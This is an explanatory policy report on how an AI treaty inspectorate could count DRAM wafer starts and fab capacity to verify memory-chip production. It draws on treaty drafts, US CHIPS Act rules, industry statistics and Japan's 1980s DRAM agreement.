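# Monitoring Total DRAM Wafer Output Under an AI Treaty

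## How memory chips are made and why AI treaties would watch them

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of computers, phones and AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. It holds the data a processor is using and loses that data when the power goes off. Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, together control about 95 per cent of world supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese firm CXMT is the fourth-largest maker.

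Several groups have drafted international agreements to stop or slow dangerous AI development, and most of these agreements depend on controlling hardware. The most detailed draft calls for factory monitoring of one type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that sits beside the most powerful AI processors. A broader scheme, total-output monitoring, would have the treaty's inspectorate, which receives and checks states' declarations, account for every DRAM wafer and all DRAM factory capacity, whatever type of memory is made. The alternative is to track memory by type, with separate rules and accounts for each. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how factories make memory chips.

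### From blank wafer to finished memory

A DRAM factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a blank disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Each wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and the industry usually states a fab's output in wafer starts per month.

The fab builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. Machines deposit a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool then projects a pattern onto the coating through a mask, a plate that carries the design of that layer. Each projection is called an exposure. Other machines etch away the unprotected material, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and then clean and polish the surface for the next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times, and a wafer spends months in the fab. The finest patterns on recent memory chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography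 tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older and cheaper deep-ultraviolet tools print the rest.

The result is a grid of billions of memory cells, each with one transistor and one capacitor. A charged capacitor stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. The charge leaks, so the chip must rewrite every cell many times a second, which is why engineers call this memory "dynamic".

A finished wafer holds on the order of a thousand identical rectangular chips, called dies. Test machines touch each die with fine probes to find memory cells that fail. Each die has spare rows and columns of cells, which the tester can switch in to replace bad ones. Some dies are beyond repair, and the share that works is called the yield. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging line seals the good dies in protective cases with contacts on the outside. These packages go through a second round of tests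 at full speed and high temperature. For a desktop computer or a server, a manufacturer solders several packages onto a small plug-in board called a memory module. In a phone or a graphics card, the packages go directly onto the main board.

HBM takes more steps to make. The fab drills narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical connections through the die. A grinding machine thins the wafer until the ends of the vias show at the back. After the dies are cut and tested, an assembly line stacks them with their vias aligned and bonds them together. A stack has up to a dozen DRAM chips on top of a "logic die" that manages the flow of data (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One bad die or poor bond can spoil the stack, so stacking has its own yield in addition to the yield of the dies. A packaging firm then mounts the stacks and the processor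 side by side in a single package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most advanced processors, dominates this packaging step.

### Four types from the same fabs

The main types of DRAM differ more in how they send data to a processor than in how they store it. The speed of that transfer, called bandwidth, depends on how many data lines connect the memory to the processor and how many bits each line carries per second.

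| Type | Where it sits | How it moves data | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | On plug-in modules | 64 data lines per module, at moderate speed | PCs and servers |
| LPDDR | On the main board, close to the processor | Low-voltage links; designers add packages to gain width | Phones, laptops, a few accelerators |
| GDDR | On the board, around a graphics processor | 32 lines per chip, each very fast | Graphics cards |
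| HBM | Inside the processor's package | 1,024 lines per stack, or 2,048 in the HBM4 generation | Large AI accelerators |

All four types store bits in the same kind of cell, and SiliconANGLE notes that HBM shares its basic circuit architecture with standard memory. They also share process nodes, the generations of manufacturing technology that the DRAM industry labels 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Micron, for instance, has made recent versions of all four (DDR5, LPDDR5X, GDDR7 and HBM3E) on its 1b process. The four types also use the same wafers and lithography tools and go through most of the same manufacturing steps.

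The types of DRAM differ in the design on the masks. A half-finished wafer of phone memory cannot become graphics memory because its layout is already in the silicon, but the same tools can make either type on the next wafer. HBM also requires the TSV steps, thinning and a stacking line. A company that has those can still move a large part of its capacity from one type to another without building a new fab. The way a fab divides its wafers among types is called its product mix.

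Makers have been changing that mix on a large scale. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, described memory companies moving wafer capacity away from commodity DRAM in response to AI demand. According to CSIS, SK Hynix, Nvidia's main memory supplier, has shifted furthest from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Phone, laptop and car makers are paying higher prices because of the resulting shortage, which is worse because each gigabyte of HBM uses more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. This evidence establishes that HBM and phone memory compete for the same wafers, but not how quickly a fab could switch between them in secret.

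### Why memory limits AI accelerators

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. To run the model, an accelerator must hold these parameters in memory and repeatedly feed them to its arithmetic units. Its memory can be too small to hold the parameters or too slow to keep the arithmetic units supplied.

Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole input at once and is usually limited by its arithmetic speed. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the parameters. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores* describes decode as usually limited by memory.

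Memory speed limits how fast an AI model can generate text. A model with 300 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 300 gigabytes. Memory that delivers 1.5 terabytes per second can supply all the parameters roughly five times a second, so a single conversation gets at most about five tokens a second if the model uses every parameter for every token. Operators can partly get around this limit by serving many conversations in one pass, and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. Memory must also hold the key-value cache, the model's record of the conversation so far, which grows with the length of the text.

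Training needs still more memory per parameter. A common method stores the parameter, a high-precision copy of it, the latest correction to it and two running averages. Together these take about 16 bytes, not counting the intermediate results of each step. At that rate, training a 300-billion-parameter model takes around 4.8 terabytes, which the developer has to spread over many accelerators.

AI demand for memory is now large relative to world output. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 per cent of global output, which implies a world output of roughly 2.25 million wafers a month. The paper also projects that data centres will consume about 70 per cent of worldwide memory output in 2026. CSIS elsewhere gives a range of 50 to 70 per cent, so the share is uncertain.

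### Accelerators without HBM

HBM is the usual choice for large accelerators because it offers the most bandwidth. It isn't the only memory on which AI models run.

The clearest current case is Intel's GPU D-Series, which the company developed under the name Crescent Island and detailed on 12 October 2026. It uses LPDDR5X, the type of memory found in phones. The Intel-branded card has 160 gigabytes, and cards built by partner companies have up to 480 gigabytes, according to Intel's own presentation of the design, *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used HBM accelerator of an earlier generation, has 80 gigabytes. Intel says one D-Series card can run models of up to 300 billion parameters, according to Mynavi News' *Intel、最大480GBメモリ搭載のAI推論向けGPU「D270」投入へ。350Wの空冷設計* (2026). Customers were receiving samples by mid-October, but Intel had given no details of a broad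 launch.

Intel's Crescent Island card trades speed for that capacity. Its memory connection is 1,280 lines wide, according to Killian (2026), *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*. A single HBM4 stack has more lines than that, and large accelerators carry several stacks. The card's bandwidth is 1.5 terabytes per second. Its peak arithmetic rate in the 8-bit number format FP8 is 1.3 petaFLOPS (1.3 thousand trillion operations a second). *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives an FP8 rate of 17.5 petaFLOPS for each of Nvidia's HBM-equipped Rubin processors.

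Intel presents the card as an inference product, but it could also train models, because the chip handles the number formats that training uses and nothing about LPDDR prevents the calculation. At 16 bytes per parameter, one 480-gigabyte card could hold the data structures needed to train a model with up to 30 billion parameters, or fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. Bigger models would need many cards working together. The cards communicate over PCI Express 5.0, a general-purpose connection that carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while Rubin's dedicated links reach 3.6 terabytes per second. Large training runs exchange data among processors constantly, so a D-Series cluster would spend much of its time waiting for data, which would make it a poor but usable machine for training a frontier model.

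GDDR is used mainly in graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card that many people also use for AI, has 32 gigabytes of GDDR7. By the same rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model of about 2 billion parameters from scratch, or to make less demanding adjustments to a larger one. In May 2026, an Asus version sold for about $3,900, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* (2026) relayed a still unconfirmed report that Nvidia was cutting production of the series because of the DRAM shortage.

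A third example, Nvidia's Rubin CPX, points the other way. Nvidia announced it in 2025 as an accelerator for prefill, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, then left it out of its 2026 developer conference. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports that the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects it in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 instead. If he is right, the most prominent GDDR accelerator will ship as an HBM accelerator. This suggests that companies strongly prefer HBM when they can get it, and that designers choose memory according to supply and purpose and can change the choice late. Hardwareluxx expects this change to require a completely new chip design, because the memory interface is part of the processor.

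### What treaty proposals say about memory

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require supervision of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these limits, states would gather their AI chips in declared facilities and track each new chip from the factory onward.

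Article VI of their draft, on chip production, includes memory. Monitoring begins at fabrication and covers the production of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. The explanatory notes propose starting with HBM production, logic dies and the steps that follow them, along with key inputs such as EUV tools. A version of the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same advice. HBM is a practical place to start because two or three companies dominate it, and inspectors could at present recognise an AI chip partly by its large HBM capacity.

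Memory is also part of the definition of a "covered chip cluster", the smallest group of chips that must sit in a declared facility. A cluster qualifies if its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, and the definition mentions no memory type. Three of the 480-gigabyte Intel cards would exceed that limit, while it would take about 25 to exceed the computing limit, if Intel's peak figure is comparable with Nvidia's. Scher and colleagues' definition would therefore cover LPDDR accelerators in use, although the production article names only HBM. Article VII, on the use of chips, would also let the treaty's technical body limit the memory bandwidth at which chips run, to help inspectors tell permitted inference from banned training.

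Other clauses might cover ordinary DRAM, depending on details negotiators have yet to settle. Article VI also covers "relevant hardware", which a later annex would define. The draft defines an "advanced computer chip" as any integrated circuit made on a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node. Recent DRAM would probably qualify, although memory and logic makers name their nodes on different scales. If it did, member states would need authorisation to sell phone or server memory to non-members, but nobody would count what they made or traded among themselves.

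Other proposals deal with chip factories in general. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small data centres may one day train a model jointly, and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on the chips it could make. They don't single out DRAM, but the method would work for any type of chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes fab inspections, limits on the number of chips a fab may produce, and restrictions on inputs such as silicon wafers. The input restrictions come closest to counting wafers, though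 their purpose is to deny supplies to a chip maker.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight such proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, and three include fab inspections. None of the comparison's categories concerns DRAM or total memory output. Koopmanschap and Barten do argue that HBM is one of the bottlenecks that make production monitoring feasible, since only three firms supply it. Searches of the web and preprint archives in October 2026 also found no published treaty proposal based on total DRAM output. The case for one therefore has to combine these general ideas about fabs with the memory industry's known practices.

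### The gap that a rule on HBM would leave

If a treaty capped only HBM, a state that wanted more AI capacity than the cap allowed could design accelerators that use LPDDR or GDDR instead. These would be slower, perhaps much slower for training. How much that matters depends on the treaty's thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak FP8 speed, would reach the supervised level of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level in two years. By the same calculation, 16 of Intel's LPDDR cards would take about 11 days and three years. A thousand of them would reach the banned level in 18 days if the links between them kept up, which they probably wouldn't, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the run would take only six months. Capping only HBM would therefore leave a real gap under this draft, even though no one would choose such hardware today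 for a frontier model.

Counting DRAM output would give inspectors a second check, from different factories and companies, on whether all AI processors have been declared. A good objection is that the count would add little if inspectors could follow every AI processor from the fab. Every accelerator needs a logic die, whatever memory surrounds it, and the MIRI draft already places logic fabrication under monitoring. The draft also treats memory as less important to training than operations per second. But it acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors out of their analysis.

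Monitoring total DRAM output closes the gap left by monitoring only HBM, because wafers stay in the count when a designer switches to another type of memory. A wafer declared as phone memory but used for accelerators would still be counted. The task is conceivable because three companies account for over 90 per cent of production. CSIS notes that new memory fabs cost $15–20 billion and take years to build, so a large secret fab would be hard to finance and hide. But the total also includes the memory in every phone, car and laptop, and it keeps changing. SEMI cites a projection of 19 per cent annual growth in bit output, which would double the world's supply of memory in about four years. With more than two million wafers produced a month, a diversion of a few thousand could easily look like an accounting error.

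## Deciding what states declare

Inspectors can only compare what they find in a fab with what its government has declared, so a treaty on total DRAM output depends heavily on the unit used in declarations. Negotiators could require states to declare their factories, the wafers that pass through them or the memory that comes out. American regulators and chip industry statisticians have both used wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production.

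### Seven possible units

| Quantity | What it shows | How inspectors could check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom area | Space available for production | Measure the building; compare plans and satellite images | New tools can raise output inside the same walls, and a finished room may stand empty |
| Installed tools | Which steps the fab can perform, and roughly how fast | Match serial numbers with the toolmakers' delivery records | Some tools may be idle, in storage or shared with another product |
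| Capacity | The most wafers the tools could start in a month | Calculate it from the tools and the process steps | The answer depends on assumed downtime, and an owner may overstate it to gain room for growth |
| Wafer starts | Silicon that entered production | Compare fab records with deliveries of blank wafers | A start on a newer node yields more memory |
| Finished wafers | Silicon that completed production | Count wafers on their way to testing | The figure lags starts by months, and false scrap reports can hide removals |
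| Good dies | Chips that work | Examine test and packaging records | An owner can label good dies as bad |
| Bits | Memory that computers can use | Multiply good dies by the memory on each | Bits grow with each new node even if the factory does not |

A fab's building and tools are hard to hide, but they give only an upper limit on output. Counts of dies and bits come closer to measuring what matters for AI, which is the memory that accelerators can use. But inspectors would have to check those counts against the company's test results and design data, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

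Wafer starts are a workable compromise. Suppliers sell blank wafers, fabs receive them, and a person can count them. The number of starts doesn't depend on yield, die size or memory type. The main weakness of wafer starts is that newer nodes fit more bits on each wafer, so the supply of bits can grow while starts stay level. A limit on starts would therefore need regular revision. A limit in bits would be harder to administer, because inspectors would have to measure every new chip design before they could check anything.

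Wafer starts aren't enough on their own, however. Capacity shows how much more a fab could make, finished wafers show whether the wafers started were completed, and cleanroom area gives early warning of expansion. A sensible declaration would include all four figures and leave the inspectorate to estimate dies and bits itself.

### Wafer starts in American law

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States. In return, a company agrees that for ten years it will not substantially expand its chipmaking in "foreign countries of concern", which include China. If it breaks the agreement, the government can recover the whole subsidy. The details are in Part 231 of Title 15 of the federal regulations, which the US Department of Commerce explained in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

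The Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) sets a different unit of capacity for each kind of plant. The unit is "wafer starts per year" for ordinary fabs, "wafers per year" for plants that make blank wafers, and "packages per year" for packaging plants. Companies had asked for a yearly figure instead of a monthly one so that a single busy month would not distort the result.

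An expansion counts as "material" if a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space increases the facility's semiconductor manufacturing capacity by more than 5 per cent. The Department of Commerce chose physical space as the trigger because, unlike wafer starts per month, it does not ordinarily fluctuate or change with routine equipment upgrades, and because the department considered it "substantially easier to monitor". A separate exemption protects existing fabs that make older types of chip, but a fab loses it if new space or an added line raises capacity by 10 per cent or more.

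The American rule therefore gives only partial support to a treaty based on wafer starts. Regulators accepted starts as a measure of capacity but found changes in the monthly number too noisy to act on. That was reasonable for a rule meant to stop companies from building large plants abroad, but inspectors looking for missing wafers need the monthly number despite the noise. Companies told the department that they regularly upgrade tools inside existing cleanrooms and that this can raise capacity. Such growth doesn't count as a material expansion, however large. The five per cent allowance is also generous for an inventory check. At a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, it amounts to 60,000 wafers a year.

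The rule's September 2023 wording referred only to expanding an "existing facility", which suggested that new fabs were exempt. In December the Department of Commerce added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing". To avoid the same gap, a DRAM treaty should require states to declare a fab when construction begins.

Companies also pointed out that most fabs do not always run at design capacity, so the planned figure and the output on the day of signing can differ widely. The department left each baseline to be settled in the agreement with that company. Rival states would need a common formula, because a state with a high baseline could add production later without appearing to expand.

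Counting wafers before they leave the fab would also avoid another dispute in the same proceedings, over tracking chips after they are sold. Chip makers objected to a requirement to establish where customers finally used their products, because chips pass through long chains of distributors and device makers. The Department of Commerce replied that companies could develop the means to track them.

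### The industry's own count

For years, chip companies pooled their production figures through the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) programme, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association published the combined results every quarter. In the third quarter of 2007, participants could start about 2.10 million integrated-circuit wafers a week and actually started 1.88 million, or 89.6 per cent of capacity (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). That left capacity for roughly 220,000 more wafers a week. A treaty that collected only wafer starts would miss such idle capacity, where a state could most easily run undeclared production.

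SICAS ended because important companies stopped taking part. In 2011 the Taiwanese contract chip makers TSMC and UMC and the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya withdrew. TSMC regarded its capacity by node and type of technology as a trade secret, as EE Times reported in *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012). UMC then left because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract chip maker in the survey, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". The market analyst Bill McClean estimated that the programme's coverage fell from 88 per cent of world capacity in the 1990s to 70 per cent before the withdrawals and 57 per cent after them. The association discontinued the report in early 2012.

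Analysts then had to work from the figures that individual companies chose to publish. *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (Design & Reuse, 2014) divided wafer shipments by capacity for TSMC and UMC and got a utilisation above 100 per cent in some quarters. It warned of differences in definition and timing. A treaty needs one set of definitions so that inspectors do not mistake an accounting difference for hidden production, or the reverse.

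Commercial databases now fill part of the gap. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* gives quarterly capacity for more than 1,000 fabs. An inspectorate could use it to help spot undeclared sites, but not as proof of what a fab made. SICAS shows that the industry can report starts and capacity in a common format. It also suggests that reporting under a DRAM treaty would have to be compulsory, because the total would be useless if even one of the three dominant suppliers did not report.

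### Japan's management of DRAM output after 1986

A government has already tried to monitor and reduce DRAM production under an international agreement. In the mid-1980s, American companies accused Japanese rivals of dumping memory chips, or selling them abroad below a fair price. The two governments settled the dispute with an agreement in 1986. Its text, reproduced in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), discouraged policies that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity" but focused mainly on costs and prices.

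Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) collected the data. A dispute panel of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, described the system in its report, *Japan* (1988). The agreement's form for reporting the cost and price of each product had 35 entries. Exporters who failed to report prices, or reported false ones, faced up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 200,000 yen. Each quarter MITI also asked all manufacturers and major users about production and demand, then published a forecast. It expected companies to keep output close to the forecast, although it had no legal power to make them.

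MITI then sought actual cuts. Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* reports that in February 1987 it advised companies to reduce output by 10 per cent. Two rounds of cuts lowered Japan's memory-chip output by 20 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*. In June MITI allowed 10 per cent more of the common 256-kilobit DRAM chips and nearly 50 per cent more of the new one-megabit chips, which held four times as much. Because MITI set targets by product, it had to revise them as the industry moved to a new generation of chips, and a target in wafers would have needed less adjustment.

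According to Irwin, companies easily evaded the early guidelines, and cheap chips leaked through other countries into the American market. There were stories of smugglers driving across the US border with chips in the boot of a car, which could hold about 25,000. The US Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of a Japanese maker, Oki Electric, into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the agreed price, and American negotiators then showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. This suggests counting chips before they leave the fab, when they are still on large wafers in a small number of buildings.

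A treaty could raise chip prices, as Japan's forecasting and monitoring may have done. Before the forecasting committee first met, a MITI official predicted that "establishment of the commission itself should have the effect of raising prices", according to the Los Angeles Times' *MITI Plans to Drive Up Chip Prices*. Singapore later told the GATT panel that DRAM prices there had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and that delivery times, previously four to six weeks, had grown to as long as three months. Singapore blamed the monitoring, while Japan said many other factors affected prices.

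The economist Kenneth Flamm argues that the agreement unintentionally encouraged a Japanese chip cartel, which began under MITI's guidance and later continued privately, according to *Flawed Policy*, a review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. After the panel ruled against Japan, the Japanese government announced that it would abolish the forecasting committee (SUNS, 1989).

This history shows that a government can collect production figures from a whole DRAM industry and use them to cut output. It is weaker evidence that other states could verify such figures, because the companies reported their own production and no foreign inspector checked their fabs.

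### A sample declaration for one fab

An imaginary fab that makes only DRAM could file the following declaration each month. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Site and status | Fab A, operating | Declare from the start of construction until the owner removes the tools |
| Cleanroom area | 60,000 square metres | Include empty and partly equipped rooms |
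| Main tools | List of models and serial numbers | Include idle and stored tools |
| Capacity | 100,000 starts a month | Assume the installed tools, the current process and normal downtime |
| Blank wafers | Opening stock 60,000; received 100,000; closing stock 61,000 | State diameter and supplier |
| Commercial DRAM starts | 90,000 | Count each wafer once, at its first process step |
| Research DRAM starts | 2,000 | Include every wafer meant to carry memory cells |
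| Starts by node | 1a: 30,000; 1b: 62,000 | Include research wafers |
| Test wafers | 7,000 | Count blanks that serve only to check tools; list reused ones separately |
| Wafers in process | 270,000 at the start of the month; 271,000 at the end | Include wafers waiting between steps |
| Finished wafers | 88,000 | Count after the last process step, before cutting |
| Scrapped wafers | 2,500 | Record the wafer's identity and the reason |
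| Wafers sent to other fabs | 500 | The receiving fab reports the same wafers as a transfer, not as new starts |
| Planned changes | None | Give notice of construction, tool moves and conversions |

These entries form two linked balances. The fab began with 60,000 blank wafers, received 100,000, and used 92,000 for DRAM and 7,000 for tests, which should leave 61,000 blanks. It also began with 270,000 wafers in process and added those 92,000. After subtracting the wafers it finished, scrapped or sent away, 271,000 should remain in process. If inspectors find only 268,000 on site, 3,000 are unaccounted for.

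States must declare the node on the form, because the inspectorate needs it to estimate how much memory the wafers could hold. They do not have to declare the memory type.

**Research lines.** Memory companies run thousands of wafers through research lines before they sell a new chip. Exempting these lines would protect sensitive work but create a loophole, because they can make working chips. The 2,000 monthly research starts in the example add up to 24,000 wafers a year, or about 24 million chips before losses, at roughly a thousand dies per wafer. Inspectors should therefore count every research wafer, but they don't need to know what the company is testing on it.

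**Converted NAND lines.** Several DRAM makers also produce NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives that keeps its contents without power. Much of the equipment is similar, so a company can convert a NAND line to DRAM by replacing some of the tools. The owner should give notice before moving those tools and report DRAM starts from the first wafer. A site that makes both products should also include its NAND starts in the blank-wafer balance. Otherwise it could receive 50,000 blanks for NAND and secretly use 5,000 of them for DRAM. Sites that make only NAND would have to report at least their tools and floor space. This would widen the treaty considerably, but without it a state could use those sites to prepare for hidden DRAM production.

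**Bonded wafers.** In some designs, one wafer carries the memory cells and another carries the circuits that control them. The fab bonds the two face to face and then cuts the pair into chips. Some NAND makers already use this method, and DRAM makers have studied it for future nodes. The US rule measures the capacity of such fabs in "stacked wafers per year", because companies argued that this matches their real output.

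That unit would be risky in a treaty. Suppose a fab starts 40,000 memory wafers and 40,000 circuit wafers and joins 38,000 pairs. Counting every start gives 80,000, double the number of memory wafers. Counting only the stacks gives 38,000 and leaves out 2,000 memory wafers. The company might have scrapped or stored them, but it might also have sent them to a secret plant for bonding. A safer rule would count the 40,000 memory wafers as DRAM starts, list the circuit wafers separately and require an account of every unpaired wafer. If a design joins two memory wafers to one circuit wafer, both memory wafers would count.

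States should also declare the actual number of wafers of each diameter and leave any conversion to the inspectorate. Industry statistics often convert capacity into equivalents of the older 200-millimetre wafer, so a 300-millimetre wafer, which has 2.25 times the area, is counted as 2.25 wafers.

### Secrecy and competition

Much of this information is what memory companies are least willing to share. In 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies to answer 26 questions on subjects such as customers, inventories and sales. The request was voluntary, but the department said it might make answers compulsory, as Lee and Yang (2021) reported in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*.

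Samsung left out customer data and inventory volumes and marked everything it submitted as confidential, according to The Asia Business Daily, while SK Hynix supplied only minimal information. South Korea's finance ministry said it had coordinated the level and content of the submissions with Washington, eeNews Analog reported. The South Korean government had therefore in effect helped negotiate how much the companies would reveal.

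A similar argument followed in 2023, when the US Commerce Department published its application guides for CHIPS Act subsidies. Applicants had to give utilisation, expected yield, initial selling prices and projected capacity by wafer type (Tom's Hardware, *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable*). Industry sources told Reuters this was like revealing corporate strategy, and South Korea's trade minister said the terms could be "burdensome" (Inquirer Business, *U.S. chip subsidy criteria could be a 'burden', says South Korea*, 2023). The country's industry minister later raised the "excessive" demands with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the two agreed to continue discussions (Taipei Times, 2023).

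The sample declaration avoids some of these difficulties, since it does not ask about customers or prices and leaves yield to be handled separately. But it does require capacity, utilisation and wafer stocks. The 2021 and 2023 requests also came from a foreign government with its own memory company to support. Korean firms might object less to a treaty that placed the same duties on Micron and CXMT, though they would still worry about leaks.

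The public also has an interest in keeping the figures secret. Companies that agree to restrict supply need to know whether their partners are secretly producing more, and they could find out if a treaty body published each company's monthly wafer starts. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. Even without an agreement, three suppliers that could see one another's output might all hold back production and let prices rise.

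A confidential aggregator could reduce this risk by collecting figures from each company and releasing only combined totals. SEMI already runs such programmes, in which companies submit data monthly or quarterly and receive a combined report that does not track suppliers' market shares.

With so few DRAM makers, though, totals don't hide much about each company's output. If the aggregator published a total for South Korea, Samsung could subtract its own output and learn SK Hynix's almost exactly. Each company could even use a world total to work out its rivals' combined output. The aggregator should therefore publish only a rounded world figure, perhaps a year late. It should not collect or publish production forecasts, because MITI's forecasts gave companies a common target. Notices of construction and tool moves would go to the inspectorate alone.

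Inspectors also can't verify a total without seeing the figures behind it. Some officials must therefore have access to the records of individual fabs, and states will worry that officials from rival countries might pass them on. To limit that risk, most of the records could stay at the fab. Each month the company would send the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the complete records. Inspectors could later recalculate the code from the records on site, which would reveal whether the company had altered them, for example after a challenge. The code would not prove that the original entries were true.

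Other governments would then see only the inspectorate's conclusion about whether a fab's accounts balanced. Some would find it hard to accept so little information from a rival, so the treaty might let them request a further inspection without receiving the underlying data.

Capping output would raise a bigger legal problem than counting it. The GATT panel found that Japan's measures restricted exports even though companies had no legal duty to follow MITI's requests. A treaty that only counted wafers could probably avoid that objection, but a cap would have competing companies restrict supply together, and governments would have to write explicit exceptions into trade and competition law.

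## Estimating capacity from lithography tools

A government that planned to hide wafers would have good reason to understate its fabs' capacity, so inspectors would need their own estimate for each fab. They could build on Wasil and colleagues' proposal to set an upper bound from the number of lithography machines. If inspectors also know how fast the machines run and how often each wafer goes through them, they can calculate the most wafers the fab could start.

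### Makers, sites and outside estimates

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projects how many wafers each of the four largest DRAM makers could start per month by the end of 2026.

| Maker | Main DRAM sites | Next large site | Projected monthly capacity, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Fifth fab at Pyeongtaek, 2028 | 720,000 |
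| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea; Wuxi, China | Yongin, South Korea, 2027 | 595,000 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung and Taoyuan, Taiwan; Manassas, United States | Boise, United States, 2027 | 385,000 |
| CXMT | Hefei and Beijing, China | Shanghai, China, 2027 | 350,000 |

A treaty would also have to cover smaller makers, including Nanya and Winbond in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists several more in China. Fujian Jinhua makes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of an older type of DDR, and about 90 per cent of that output goes to Huawei, which designs AI accelerators. SwaySure is building a DRAM line in Shenzhen. YMTC, China's main NAND maker, is testing DRAM on about 5,000 wafers a month and has reserved roughly half of its next fab for DRAM.

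The four large makers could together start 2.05 million wafers a month. Rißka, in *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, reported a total of about 2 million from another firm, Citrini Research, and described it as a theoretical maximum.

Estimates for single companies can differ more. CXMT's three working fabs can each make around 100,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 in all, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* cites Counterpoint Research and TrendForce for a 2026 figure of about 320,000. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) cites Citrini's estimate of 350,000 to 375,000 by the end of the year. The highest figure is 25 per cent above the lowest. Timing explains some of the gap, since CXMT is adding capacity throughout the year.

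Estimates may also differ because some analysts count output and others count capacity. Citrini put CXMT's output at 720,000 wafers a quarter at the end of 2025, or 240,000 a month, while Wang and colleagues put its capacity at about 265,000 a month. The two figures would be consistent if CXMT was using about 91 per cent of its capacity.

The figures for SK Hynix agree better. Tech Times (2026), citing the South Korean trade publication The Elec, reported that the company could start about 550,000 wafers a month in June, including 200,000 at Wuxi. Its new M15X fab in Cheongju was due to add 40,000 in the second half of the year. That would bring the total to 590,000, close to the 595,000 in the table, although both estimates may come from the same equipment suppliers.

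Forecasts of the world total are less certain. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 per cent of the world total, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Wang and colleagues also forecast 500,000 but put the share at about 17 per cent. These shares imply world totals of about 3.3 million and 2.9 million wafers a month respectively, a difference larger than CXMT's present capacity.

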